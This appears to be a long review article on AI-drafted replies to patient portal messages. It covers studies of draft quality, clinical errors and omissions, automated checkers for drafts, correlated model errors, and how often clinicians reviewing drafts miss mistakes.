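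Giving the model more of the patient's record may improve its drafts. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) compared Epic's drafts with those from two systems that the Mayo Clinic runs itself. In the Mayo systems, one model searches the hospital's electronic record and a separate radiotherapy database. A second model, either GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, then writes the reply. Six clinicians with access to the patients' records rated drafts for 51 messages from early 2026, without knowing which system had written each draft.

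Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 for overall quality on a five-point scale, against 4.27 for the GPT-4.1 system and 4.39 for the Gemini system. The clinicians thought that about 70% of the Mayo drafts needed no editing, compared with 28% of Epic's. Some reviewers complained that Epic's drafts offered reassurance without answering the question. Epic's drafts also became less complete as the messages became harder, while the completeness of the Mayo drafts hardly changed.

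The systems differed in their models and instructions as well as their access to the record, so the comparison can't show how much the extra access contributed. The researchers also excluded messages that depended on an earlier conversation or an attached image, which any of the systems would have handled poorly. At least one draft benefited from information that staff had entered after the patient wrote, which would not be available to a tool in live use.

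Despite the higher ratings, some drafts contained clinical mistakes. All three systems advised one man with prostate cancer to repeat his PSA test, a blood test used to monitor the disease, every six months, which was wrong in his circumstances. The Gemini system incorrectly told another patient to fast before a PSA test, and it mentioned a medication that wasn't in a patient's chart. These examples come from the clinicians' free-text comments. Cao's team did not check every draft for errors, so the error rate is unknown. The systems' ratings differed less for correctness than for completeness or empathy, and the clinicians agreed least about correctness.

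### Too many answers and too few questions

The largest study of what drafts contain is *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), from Dartmouth. The researchers collected about 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care clinicians at a rural health system. They used nearly all of these for training and 700 messages for testing.

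To decide what a good reply contains, the researchers first interviewed 11 physicians and nurses and labelled real replies sentence by sentence. They found eight themes: empathy, questions about symptoms, questions about medication, medical assessment, medical planning, logistics, care coordination and contingency planning. Medical assessment includes explaining a test result or the likely cause of a symptom. Contingency planning means telling the patient what to do if things get worse.

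They then built three test sets. The first paired 300 real messages with the replies clinicians had sent. For the second, four experienced nurses wrote new replies to another 300 messages and included everything they would want to say if they had unlimited time. The third contained 100 partly artificial messages, which primary care clinicians answered in the same way. With each message, the models received the patient's age range, sex, list of health problems, recent diagnoses and medications.

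To estimate how much editing a draft would need, the researchers' software splits the clinician's reply into sentences and looks for matching content in the draft. The clinician would have to add any sentence that has no match and delete anything left over in the draft. Suppose the clinician wrote four sentences, the draft has eight, and two match. The draft covers half of the clinician's reply (its recall is 50%), but only a quarter of the draft is useful (its precision is 25%). The F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.33. A second score compares only the themes, so a draft that includes a question about symptoms gets credit even if the clinician would have asked a different one.

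The table shows how often replies contained five of the themes, averaged over the three test sets. The model figures come from three small models (Llama 3, Aloe and Qwen3) that a hospital can run on its own computers. An automatic classifier labelled the themes, so the percentages are estimates.

| Content of the reply | Clinicians | Unadapted models | Models given a list of the themes | Models after TADPOLE training |
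|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 94% | 28% |
| Medical planning | 19% | 82% | 79% | 31% |
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 26% | 29% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 13% | 20% |
| Contingency planning | 22% | 18% | 18% | 25% |

Drafts from unadapted models contained medical opinions and plans far more often than clinicians' replies did, and almost never included a question. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug who wrote about constant nausea. The draft suggested the drug might require changes to her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

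Seegmiller's team warns that such drafts could lead to overdiagnosis and overtreatment. The concern is reasonable, but the researchers counted how often drafts contained an assessment or a plan, not how many were wrong.

The finding about questions also depends heavily on which clinicians' replies serve as the comparison. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 79% of their replies to the partly artificial messages and the nurses did so in 23% of theirs, but only 5% of the replies that clinicians had actually sent contained such a question. Busy clinicians may have phoned the patient or booked a visit instead, or they may not have asked. The excess of medical opinion is a firmer result, because clinicians gave an assessment in 31% to 38% of replies in every set.

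The researchers also tried three larger models (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS) on the 100 partly artificial messages. Without guidance, these models also did poorly on questions about symptoms, with an average theme score of 0.36 out of 1. Listing the eight themes in the prompt raised the score to 0.79, so a hospital that controls its prompts could fix much of this problem with a simple change. Scores on medication questions improved less, from 0.16 to 0.37.

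### What TADPOLE changed

The Dartmouth team also developed a training method called TADPOLE and applied it to the three small models. The university's news article mentions six models, but the paper reports TADPOLE results only for these three. The team first trained each model on the 144,000 real conversations set aside for this purpose, then had it draft replies to 8,000 messages. For each draft, a larger model wrote one version with more content on a particular theme, such as questions about symptoms, and another with that content removed. Finally, the team trained the small model on these pairs to make it more likely to produce the fuller version.

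Training on real replies alone reduced the share of drafts with a medical assessment to 23%, but only 2% asked about symptoms. Adding the pairs raised the share asking about symptoms to 29% and kept assessments close to the clinicians' rate. The models also discussed care coordination, for example by promising to get in touch later, more often than clinicians, who did so in 45% of their replies. The unadapted models did so in 78% of their drafts. That share fell to 69% after training on real replies alone but rose to 83% when the pairs were added.

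The drafts also left out more content. On the messages that the nurses answered, the share of the draft worth keeping rose from 7% to 13%, but the share of the nurse's reply that the draft covered fell from 26% to 18%. Clinicians would have less to delete but more to add. The F1 score weights additions and deletions equally, but omissions may matter more for safety because a clinician can see an unnecessary paragraph in the draft but has to think of a missing question unprompted.

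The best TADPOLE model scored 0.25 for matching content, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro with the list of themes (0.26). Seegmiller and colleagues interpret this as about a quarter less editing. They based the estimate on comparing texts and did not time anyone editing a draft.

A score of 0.26 is slightly higher than what clinicians achieve. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another's, the average score was 0.24. Clinicians answer the same message so differently that no single draft could match them all.

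Some of these differences affect safety. Three clinicians each answered the same 40 messages. In 47% of cases, none of them told the patient what to do if things got worse, and there was no case in which all three did. Some clinicians told the researchers that this advice burdens patients more than it helps them. A developer deciding whether drafts should include it has to take a side in a disagreement among clinicians.

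### Misjudged urgency

An earlier study, *The effect of using a large language model to respond* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), looked at harm more directly. In 2023, the researchers had GPT-4 write 100 scenarios in which cancer patients asked about a symptom. An oncologist corrected the scenarios, and GPT-4 then drafted the replies. Six radiation oncologists each answered 26 messages, then edited GPT-4's drafts and judged what would happen if someone sent them unedited.

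Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* reports that 58% of the drafts were safe and usable as written, while 7.7% posed a safety risk. The 7.7% represents 12 of the oncologists' 156 ratings, 11 for a risk of severe harm and one for a risk of death. It is a share of ratings rather than drafts because two oncologists rated 56 of the scenarios.

The errors in the dangerous drafts were mostly about urgency rather than medical facts. The drafts averaged 169 words, compared with 34 for the oncologists' own replies. They contained more education and self-care advice but were less likely to include an instruction to come in. For example, a chemotherapy patient who mentions a fever might receive accurate advice about fluids and rest when she needs to go to hospital at once. The oncologists' edited replies also stayed close to the drafts, which suggests automation bias.

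These percentages are weak evidence about current tools, because the scenarios were artificial and the 2023 version of GPT-4 is now outdated. Other studies with models of that period were more reassuring. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, describe one in which urologists judged that GPT-3.5's replies to 100 real messages carried minimal risk of harm. In another, retina specialists found GPT-4's answers about as safe as those of experts. The results may differ partly because the questions did, since people having cancer treatment can become seriously ill very quickly.

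The two 2026 studies used much newer models, but neither estimated how much harm an unedited draft could do, so neither updates the 7.7% figure. The Dartmouth team measured likely editing, and the Mayo team measured perceived quality. The PSA advice does show, however, that newer models can still misjudge what a particular patient needs.

### Administrative, informational and clinical messages

Epic's four categories sort messages by subject, but the risk depends on the decision the reply requires. Sorting messages into administrative, informational and clinical is more useful.

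Replying to an administrative message requires knowing how the clinic works. Suppose a patient asks the clinic to send her vaccination record to her new employer. If the draft names the wrong form, she may lose a day and have to write again, but she will probably discover the mistake, and it is unlikely to injure her.

An informational message asks for an explanation, as in "The portal has flagged my potassium as slightly high. What does that mean?" A draft might correctly explain that small rises are common and often harmless. But for a patient with kidney disease who takes a drug that raises potassium, the same result may call for a prompt repeat test, because very high potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm. The patient is unlikely to notice this mistake, because the explanation is true of most people.

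A clinical message requires a decision about care. For example, a man writes, "I started lamotrigine for my epilepsy two weeks ago and now I have a rash. Should I keep taking it?" Most of these rashes are harmless, but a few are the start of a life-threatening skin reaction. Stopping the drug suddenly can also bring on seizures, so a confident answer either way could hurt him. A clinician needs to ask about fever, blisters and sores in the mouth, and probably to see the rash that day.

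Some evidence supports starting automation with administrative messages. In a small vascular surgery test, Hu's team found that GPT-4 answered all 20 administrative questions appropriately and completely, but only 75% of 20 complex medical ones. The researchers wrote the questions themselves, basing them on real portal messages.

Results were worse for real clerical messages in a pilot at Ohio State. Two physicians read 201 drafts from the pilot and noted strengths and limitations in five areas, including building rapport, gathering information and delivering it. They found only strengths in 26% of the drafts, only limitations in 27% and both in 46%. The drafts were best at polite phrases and common next steps, and weaker at asking suitable questions and giving the information the patient needed.

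The physicians found problems with the information in 53% of the clerical drafts, compared with 40% of the general ones. They would have used 45% of the clerical drafts and 57% of the general ones. Among the clerical drafts with information problems, nearly three-quarters did not address what the patient wanted to know, and a third contained inaccurate assumptions about how the clinic worked.

The Ohio State tool used GPT-3.5, so a newer model would probably do better, but it would still need to be given information such as which desk handles a form. The team chose the messages for variety, so the percentages may not match those of an ordinary inbox. The reviewers saw only the message and the draft, so they would have missed any conflict between the draft and the patient's chart.

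Sorting is hardest when a patient combines two kinds of message. Suppose a woman writes, "Please renew my naproxen, it's really helping my knee. My stools have gone black, but I expect that's my new diet." She thinks she is only asking for a refill, but black stools are a classic sign of stomach bleeding, which naproxen, a painkiller, can cause. Renewing the prescription could make the bleeding worse.

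Software that gives each message a single category could easily file this one under medications. The prompt would then include her medication list, and the draft might confirm the renewal and name her usual pharmacy. Every statement in that draft could match the record. To catch the danger, the software would have to check for new symptoms before sorting the message by subject, and use the most serious sentence to determine who reads it and how soon.

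## Software checks on drafts

The simplest software checks are fixed rules that compare details in a draft, such as names and doses, with the patient's record. Others use a second language model to check the draft for problems. Depending on the result, the system can block the draft, send it back for rewriting or show the clinician a warning.

### Fixed rules

Suppose a draft message to Mrs Jones includes an instruction to keep taking 50 mg of metoprolol, a heart drug, twice a day. The software can check that the name in the greeting matches the chart, find metoprolol in her medication list, and compare the dose and frequency. If the list gives 25 mg, the software can hold the draft back. These checks need almost no computing power and always give the same answer for the same draft and record.

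*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* describes a strict software check. A model extracts up to nine components from the directions for a medicine, and a rule compares them with the medication catalogue. If the model extracts the verb "apply" but the catalogue entry is for a tablet that patients "take", the system stops and suggests nothing.

*The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (2024) tested a rule that compares drug names in a model's English text with those in the Japanese source. The rule missed some misspelled names when the correct spelling appeared elsewhere in the text, because the software had already found a match. A poorly designed check could similarly miss a wrong dose in a discharge summary that gives the right dose in another paragraph.

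Rules can also cover negation, timing and units. The system in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) splits a summary into short statements and tests each one against the record. It marks any statement that fails as unsupported, and an expert can then review it. One of its rules flags facts that are in the record but not in the summary. A summary is supposed to leave out most of the chart, so this rule would flag almost everything if applied to a whole chart, and someone would still have to decide which facts matter.

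The medication list may also be out of date. Rules check only for problems their developers anticipated. For example, they would pass a draft that renewed naproxen for the woman with black stools. A developer could add a rule for this case, but patients describe bleeding in many ways, and there are many other dangerous combinations.

### Checks by a second model

A language model can compare meanings as well as words. *VeriFact* (2025) describes a system that breaks a draft into separate facts, searches the patient's record for passages relevant to each fact, and has a language model decide whether they support it. A hospital could use the resulting score to reject or revise a draft before a clinician sees it.

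This approach is suited to finding hallucinations, but Grolleau and colleagues point out that the record may contain outdated information and that the system cannot identify which facts matter most for a particular patient. They also cite research in which some models split the same text into up to 2.6 times as many facts as others. A score based on the share of supported facts therefore depends partly on how the model divides the sentences.

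### A checker that looks up past replies

A portal reply can be wrong even if the record supports every statement in it. It may reflect a misunderstanding of the question, leave out a warning or tell the patient to ring the wrong desk. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker for these errors, built at Stanford and called retrieval-augmented error checking (RAEC). "Retrieval-augmented" means the software looks up relevant material and gives it to the model along with the task.

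Physicians and researchers first drafted a list of possible errors, with 37 codes in six broad domains. OpenAI's o3-mini model then labelled the errors in 1,000 real exchanges, each consisting of a patient's message, the draft reply and the clinician's final reply. It proposed 13 new codes for errors that no existing code fitted. A physician reviewed the proposals, merged duplicates, split codes that were too broad, and worked through another 100 messages by hand. The final taxonomy has 59 codes in five domains: clinical reasoning, communication quality and readability, privacy and security, bias and stigmatization, and accessibility. The codes range from the wrong name in the greeting to a missed escalation.

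RAEC works in two stages. In the first, a model receives the patient's message, the draft and the chart data that was available for drafting, and checks the draft for errors. If it finds one, it writes a short explanation. In the second, the model receives the definitions of all 59 codes and chooses those that apply, with a confidence score and a reason for each. Drafts that pass the first stage skip the second, so any errors in them go undetected.

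The software also gives the model up to five similar messages from the archive, with the replies that clinicians wrote. It first narrows the archive to the same physician, department and specialty, then ranks the messages by how similar they are in meaning to the new one. These examples can show how a clinic usually handles a request, such as whether it asks patients with a certain symptom to book a visit. A physician who reviewed 56 of these searches found that about 86% returned helpful examples.

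To measure the checker's accuracy, the researchers compared its error labels on 100 drafts with one physician's. They tested the checker with and without the past replies.

| Measure | Without past replies | With past replies |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with exactly the same error codes as the physician | 33% | 50% |
| Physician's error codes that the checker found (recall, or sensitivity) | 29% | 58% |
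| Checker's error codes that the physician also gave (precision) | 23% | 44% |
| Recall for broad domains | 58% | 64% |
| Precision for broad domains | 47% | 59% |

With past replies, the checker found 59 of the physician's 102 error labels instead of 30, and produced 75 false labels instead of 102. But the 50% agreement includes drafts in which neither the checker nor the physician found an error. The physician found no errors in 43 drafts, so a checker that never flagged anything would have scored 43%, better than the version without past replies.

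The recall of 58% is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers chose the sample so that the software had flagged half of the drafts, whereas each version of the software flagged only about a fifth of a larger set of 1,570. The sample therefore contains too few unflagged drafts, where missed errors would be. The standard was also a single physician's labels, so some disagreements between the software and the physician may be matters of opinion.

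The checker and the physician tended to find different problems. The checker found communication faults in 32 drafts and the physician in 16, partly because the checker often flagged clear instructions as ambiguous. The physician found more faults in clinical reasoning and many more violations of the clinic's working rules. Staff may never have written those rules down, and the checker sometimes missed them even when the past replies contained examples.

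A checker that uses past replies as a guide may also accept clinicians' unsafe habits. If a clinic's doctors rarely tell patients what to do when symptoms get worse, the checker will treat a draft without that advice as normal. Clinicians in the Dartmouth study often left this advice out.

### Testing for facts that physicians named

A checker needs some idea of what a text should contain to find an omission. MedFactEval, which Grolleau's team used to score draft discharge summaries, relies on three key facts that physicians name for each patient. Ten language models decide by majority vote whether a draft includes each fact and whether it contradicts that fact.

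To test these verdicts, Grolleau and colleagues had seven senior physicians judge 60 summaries of 30 hospital stays for the same facts, and treated the physicians' majority view as the correct answer. For the 30 summaries written with GPT-4o, the ten models' majority verdict agreed with the panel at a kappa of 0.81. Individual physicians, each compared with the other six, averaged 0.67. For the 30 summaries written with DeepSeek-R1, the models' kappa was 0.75, only 0.02 above the physicians' average.

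The researchers decided in advance that the models could be at most 0.10 worse than a single physician. The GPT-4o result meets that standard comfortably. The DeepSeek result is weaker than the paper suggests, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.11 to 0.15, and the lower end is just past the limit.

The comparison shows that a group of models can detect fairly reliably whether a named fact is present, but it does not show that the physicians named the right facts. Of the 90 facts in the test, 46 concerned diagnoses, 36 concerned changes in treatment and only five were follow-up actions. A summary could contain all three of its named facts and pass the test, yet omit a scan that the patient needs in six weeks.

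### Finding omissions without a list from physicians

Simply asking a model whether anything is missing works badly. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 pairs of notes from medical consultations. One note in each pair was correct, and the other had a fact missing, added or altered. The models checking the notes also received the consultation transcript.

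The researchers first measured how often a checker gave the faulty note a lower score than the correct one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Eight checker designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The checker Fox's team uses in its own work scored 0.52 for omissions. Rewording the instructions or asking the model eight times instead of once made little difference.

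Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct notes. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. This explains why MedFactEval can do well at a task other checkers do badly at, since checking whether a summary mentions a new blood clot is much easier than checking whether anything is missing. The second version still missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with an omission, and it did worst when a fact was missing from its proper place but mentioned elsewhere, as when a note leaves out an examination finding but refers to it in the diagnosis.

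A transcript of one consultation is short enough for a model to list its facts. A hospital stay produces hundreds of sentences of notes, most of which don't belong in a summary. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a small model on old discharge summaries to predict which sentences from the notes a clinician would include. For a new draft, the software picks the 100 sentences with the highest scores, and a language model checks whether the draft covers each one. Any that the draft doesn't cover are treated as possible omissions.

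Two clinicians reviewed the system's top ten possible omissions for each of 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of the 250 (56%), and both confirmed 71 (28%). When a language model chose the important sentences instead, those counts were 83 and 17. In 24 of the 25 summaries, the system found at least one omission that both clinicians thought mattered.

These results suggest that drafts from a fairly recent model still leave out important information. They do not show how many omissions the system missed, because nobody read the full records to count them all. The clinicians also saw no decoys, so it is unclear how readily they would have confirmed an unimportant omission. Because the system learns from what doctors usually include, an unusual but vital finding could rank too low for the software to check.

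### Separate scores for clinical risk and hallucination

*CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to answer patients directly. It scores clinical risk and hallucination risk separately, because true statements can be dangerous and not all false ones are. One model first sorts the patient's question and may ask about details such as pregnancy or the severity of symptoms. GPT-4o-mini then writes an answer, and a small Llama model scores it for each risk from 1 (lowest) to 5. In one example, an answer that attributes migraines to an invented hormone pathway scores 2 for clinical risk and 3 for hallucination.

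The system releases an answer only if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise, it sends the answer back with an explanation of the problem, up to three times. If the answer still fails, the system blocks it and tells the patient to consult a health professional.

On three sets of test questions, CareGuardAI's own scoring models rated at least 98.7% of its answers acceptable, compared with 60% to 87% of those from GPT-4o-mini alone. The same models decided which answers to release, so any error they consistently miss counts as a success. In a separate test with 200 samples, the hallucination score distinguished correct answers from invented ones moderately well (0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). No clinician took part in the system's decisions. Its developers acknowledge that it sends patients with minor questions to a clinician too often.

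### When the checker makes the same mistake as the drafter

A checker is most useful when it catches what the drafting model missed, which is unlikely if both receive the same incomplete information. RAEC receives only the chart data that was available for drafting, so if a diagnosis is missing from that data, neither the drafter nor the checker has it.

Checking software can catch more errors if it has information that the drafting tool lacked. A system like VeriFact, which searches the whole record, could find an old diagnosis that the drafting tool never received. Repeating the check just before a doctor signs a discharge summary could also pick up results that arrived after the draft was written. Neither approach would catch information missing from the record, such as a phone call that nobody documented.

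Models can also share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers that 71 models gave to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. After allowing for other factors, models from the same company agreed on errors only 2 to 7 percentage points more often across two large sets of questions. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Buying the checker from another vendor may therefore help less than a hospital would expect.

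Adding more checkers has a similar problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent checkers a group is worth with this formula:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of checkers and r is the average correlation between their errors. For ten models with a correlation of 0.206, the formula gives 10 / 2.85, or about 3.5. Three of the strongest models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to only 1.4 independent checkers.

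Neither study used clinical drafts, so the numbers can't be applied directly to MedFactEval's ten models. They do show why a unanimous vote deserves less confidence than ten independent opinions. To measure how often the models miss the same errors, a hospital would need a set of drafts whose errors clinicians had already identified.

### From stored data to live use

The results for RAEC, MedFactEval, OmitEHR and CareGuardAI all come from stored records or test questions, so they don't show whether a check prevented harm to a patient or how clinicians responded to its warnings. Grolleau's team planned to use MedFactEval on a ward, where the treating clinician would name a few essential facts and the models would immediately check the draft against them. The list of facts would then be specific to the patient, but writing it would give a busy doctor another task.

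A checker may also perform differently on real notes than on a test set. When Fox and colleagues tried their checkers on 261 notes from commercial note-writing products, none of the cut-off scores chosen on the test set carried over. A hospital would need to set its own cut-offs using local drafts, and probably recheck them whenever the drafting model changes.

Speed seems less of an obstacle. OmitEHR took 18 to 20 seconds and cost 3 to 13 US cents per summary, which is acceptable for a draft prepared before the doctor opens it. CareGuardAI averaged 13.8 seconds, which is more noticeable when a patient is waiting for an answer.

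Stanford's stored messages also suggest that many warnings would be wasted on drafts that clinicians would discard anyway. Clinicians had used only 132 of the 1,570 drafts that Chen and colleagues checked. Of the 1,025 errors that RAEC flagged with the help of past replies, 989 were in discarded drafts. Used drafts averaged 0.27 flagged errors, compared with 0.69 for discarded drafts, which suggests that clinicians were already rejecting many of the worst drafts. Wrong names and incomplete answers were more common in the discarded drafts.

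The drafts clinicians used had slightly higher rates of missed escalation, omitted advice about worsening symptoms, and overlooked alternative diagnoses. The differences were no more than about one percentage point, or one or two drafts, and they depend on an imperfect checker's labels. But they fit the concern that clinicians overlook omissions more easily than obvious mistakes.

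## Clinician review before sending

Most hospitals that use drafted replies rely on a clinician to catch errors made by the model and any software check. The clinician may know the patient, which gives her an advantage over software, but she reads drafts between other tasks and is prone to automation bias.

### A simulation with faulty drafts

In a simulation published in 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues tested whether physicians notice errors in drafted replies. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with a draft to review and edit. Four of the drafts contained errors.

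Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft misspelled a medication's name, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug, although the message described typical signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that can be fatal without prompt treatment.

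On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each one, and only one physician corrected all four. Five noticed the problem with the reply about the child. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each draft unedited.

These figures also show that physicians can edit a draft without catching its errors. At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, but no more than 45% sent the draft unedited. So for each faulty draft, at least one physician in five changed something and left the error in. A hospital that monitors review by counting edited drafts would treat these cases as evidence that review was working.

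In a survey after the exercise, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them and 75% considered them safe to use. Yet 19 of the 20 had sent at least one draft containing an error, so at least 14 of those 19 must have considered the drafts safe. Clinicians' confidence in a drafting tool is therefore weak evidence that they are catching its mistakes.

The simulation was small, and its average covers both a spelling mistake and two possible emergencies. The patients were also fictitious. A physician who had treated the child for years might have thought of diabetes immediately, and would have had more reason to worry about being wrong.

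### How many harmful drafts reach patients

A simple formula shows how much depends on the clinician:

harmful drafts sent = N × p × (1 − c) × (1 − d)

Of N drafts, a share p would cause harm if sent unchanged. The software check catches a share c of these harmful drafts, and the clinician catches a share d of those it misses.

Suppose a hospital produces 10,000 drafts and 1% of them are harmful. The 1% is illustrative, since the true rate depends on the model, the patients and the definition of harm. If the hospital has no software check (c = 0) and its clinicians catch a third of the harmful drafts, as in the simulation, it sends 10,000 × 0.01 × 1 × 2/3, or about 67, harmful messages. If they catch 95%, it sends five. In both cases, the hospital could truthfully report that a clinician reviews every draft.

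Clinicians may catch a smaller share of errors in daily work than in the simulation, where 22% of the drafts were faulty, because errors are rarer. If 1% of drafts were harmful, a physician who reviews 20 a day would see one harmful draft a week. Biro's team suspected that the physicians' attention had already declined during the exercise because most of the drafts were fine, and months of good drafts would give them more reason to relax. Knowing the patient, however, should help clinicians catch more errors. The simulation can't show which effect is larger, so one third is a starting point for the calculation rather than an estimate for any real clinic.

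### When both checks miss the same errors

Hospitals can easily misuse the formula by measuring the software and the clinicians separately and multiplying the results. Multiplying is valid only if clinicians catch the errors that the software misses as often as they catch other errors.

Suppose that 50 of the 100 harmful drafts contain a wrong dose and the other 50 leave out an urgent warning. The software catches every wrong dose but none of the omissions, so c is 50%. In a separate test without the software, the clinicians catch 33 of the 100 drafts, all with wrong doses. Multiplying the two miss rates, 50% and 67%, predicts that about 33 harmful drafts will reach patients. The actual number is 50, because the clinicians catch only wrong doses, which the software has already removed. To predict the number correctly, the hospital would have to measure d using only drafts that had passed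 the software check.

A Spanish experiment shows that physicians and models tend to make some of the same mistakes. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients who had hard-to-diagnose conditions. In about half of the consultations, chosen at random, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the others, the assistant still produced suggestions, but the physician never saw them.

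In 19 of the 47 consultations (40%) where the model's hidden suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it. The model couldn't have influenced these physicians, so the same misleading symptoms must have led to both errors. A physician reviewing a draft with one of these mistakes would probably find it convincing.

Physicians matched the assistant's wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they could see it, and less often when it was hidden. Over-reliance would produce this difference, but it could also be due to chance (P = 0.09). After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points (95% CI −3 to 37). Hiding some suggestions was the most useful part of the design, because without that comparison a reader might have attributed the whole 57% to automation bias. One of the study's three listed affiliations is Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

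A software check can also make the clinician less careful. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how artificial intelligence affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which ten specialists who read breast X-rays for the UK's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without prompts from software that marks suspicious areas. For cancers that the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included more software errors than usual.

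Breast X-rays are very different from portal messages, but these percentages show what could go wrong. With no software check, clinicians who catch 71 of 100 harmful drafts send the other 29. Suppose the hospital adds a check that catches half of the harmful drafts, and the clinicians relax and catch only 39% of the remaining 50. They would send about 30, so the check would not have reduced the number of harmful messages sent. A hospital that adds a software check therefore needs to measure its clinicians' performance again, particularly if the screen shows a reassuring label such as "no problems found".

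### Over-reliance and the effort of checking

Experience only partly protects against wrong advice. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for breast X-rays, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. Real systems make far fewer errors, so the experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often it does so at work.

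*Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites some evidence from practice. In a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary heart rhythm or anti-clotting drugs. These clinicians caught a much larger share of errors than the physicians who reviewed drafts in Biro's simulation.

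One possible reason is that a doctor can check the computer's label by looking at the tracing. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites research showing that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. Sánchez similarly argues that a doctor can look at a spot that software marks on an X-ray, but checking a suggested diagnosis takes almost as much thought as making one.

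Human review is well suited to notes dictated with speech recognition software. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often produces an odd sentence, which alerts the reader. The draft about the child's stomach bug would have contained no odd sentence, so to find the mistake, a physician had to put the draft aside and ask what else could cause the symptoms.

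Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, because most of the physicians in Biro's study also left the misspelled medication uncorrected. They may have been reading for general sense, or they may have recognised the intended drug and not bothered to fix the spelling.

Clinicians also differ greatly in how much they edit drafts. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes software that listens to a consultation and drafts the visit note. Physicians left 15% of the drafts unedited and changed a median of 9% of the words. One physician changed an average of 2% of the words and another changed 69%. The figures cover only 960 of 7,545 notes, and heavy editing may reflect personal style more than careful checking. Still, a hospital's average detection rate could hide a few clinicians who send almost every draft unchanged.

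The problem also occurs with human advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it came from an AI system or a human expert. A senior doctor who signs letters drafted by a trusted junior colleague runs the same risk, though the junior has usually met the patient.

### Errors that clinicians make without drafts

Supporters of drafting tools can reply that clinicians also make mistakes without them. Biro's simulation can't show whether the drafts led to more mistakes, because all 20 physicians received them and no control group answered the same messages unaided. Some of the 15 who missed the child's ketoacidosis might also have missed it without a draft.

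Drafting with clinician review makes messaging safer for patients only if it produces fewer harmful replies than clinicians working alone. In the example above, weak review let through 67 harmful messages in 10,000. If the same clinicians would have sent 100 harmful replies without drafts, the tool would have reduced harm even though they missed most of its errors. If they would have sent 30, the tool would have more than doubled the number of harmful replies.

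One study, *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), compares AI-assisted answers with unaided ones. Nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft from GPT-4o, and a third changed the draft by giving the model instructions. Two other surgeons rated each answer without knowing which method had produced it.

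Harmful ratings were rare in all three groups. Answers that surgeons wrote unaided received 14, compared with seven for drafts they edited directly and five for drafts they changed through instructions. The drafted answers also scored higher for accuracy and completeness. Unaided answers averaged 90 characters, compared with 335 for directly edited drafts, and very short answers can leave out essential warnings. One answer that raters considered harmful told a patient that bed rest was unnecessary and normal activities could resume, without mentioning any restrictions.

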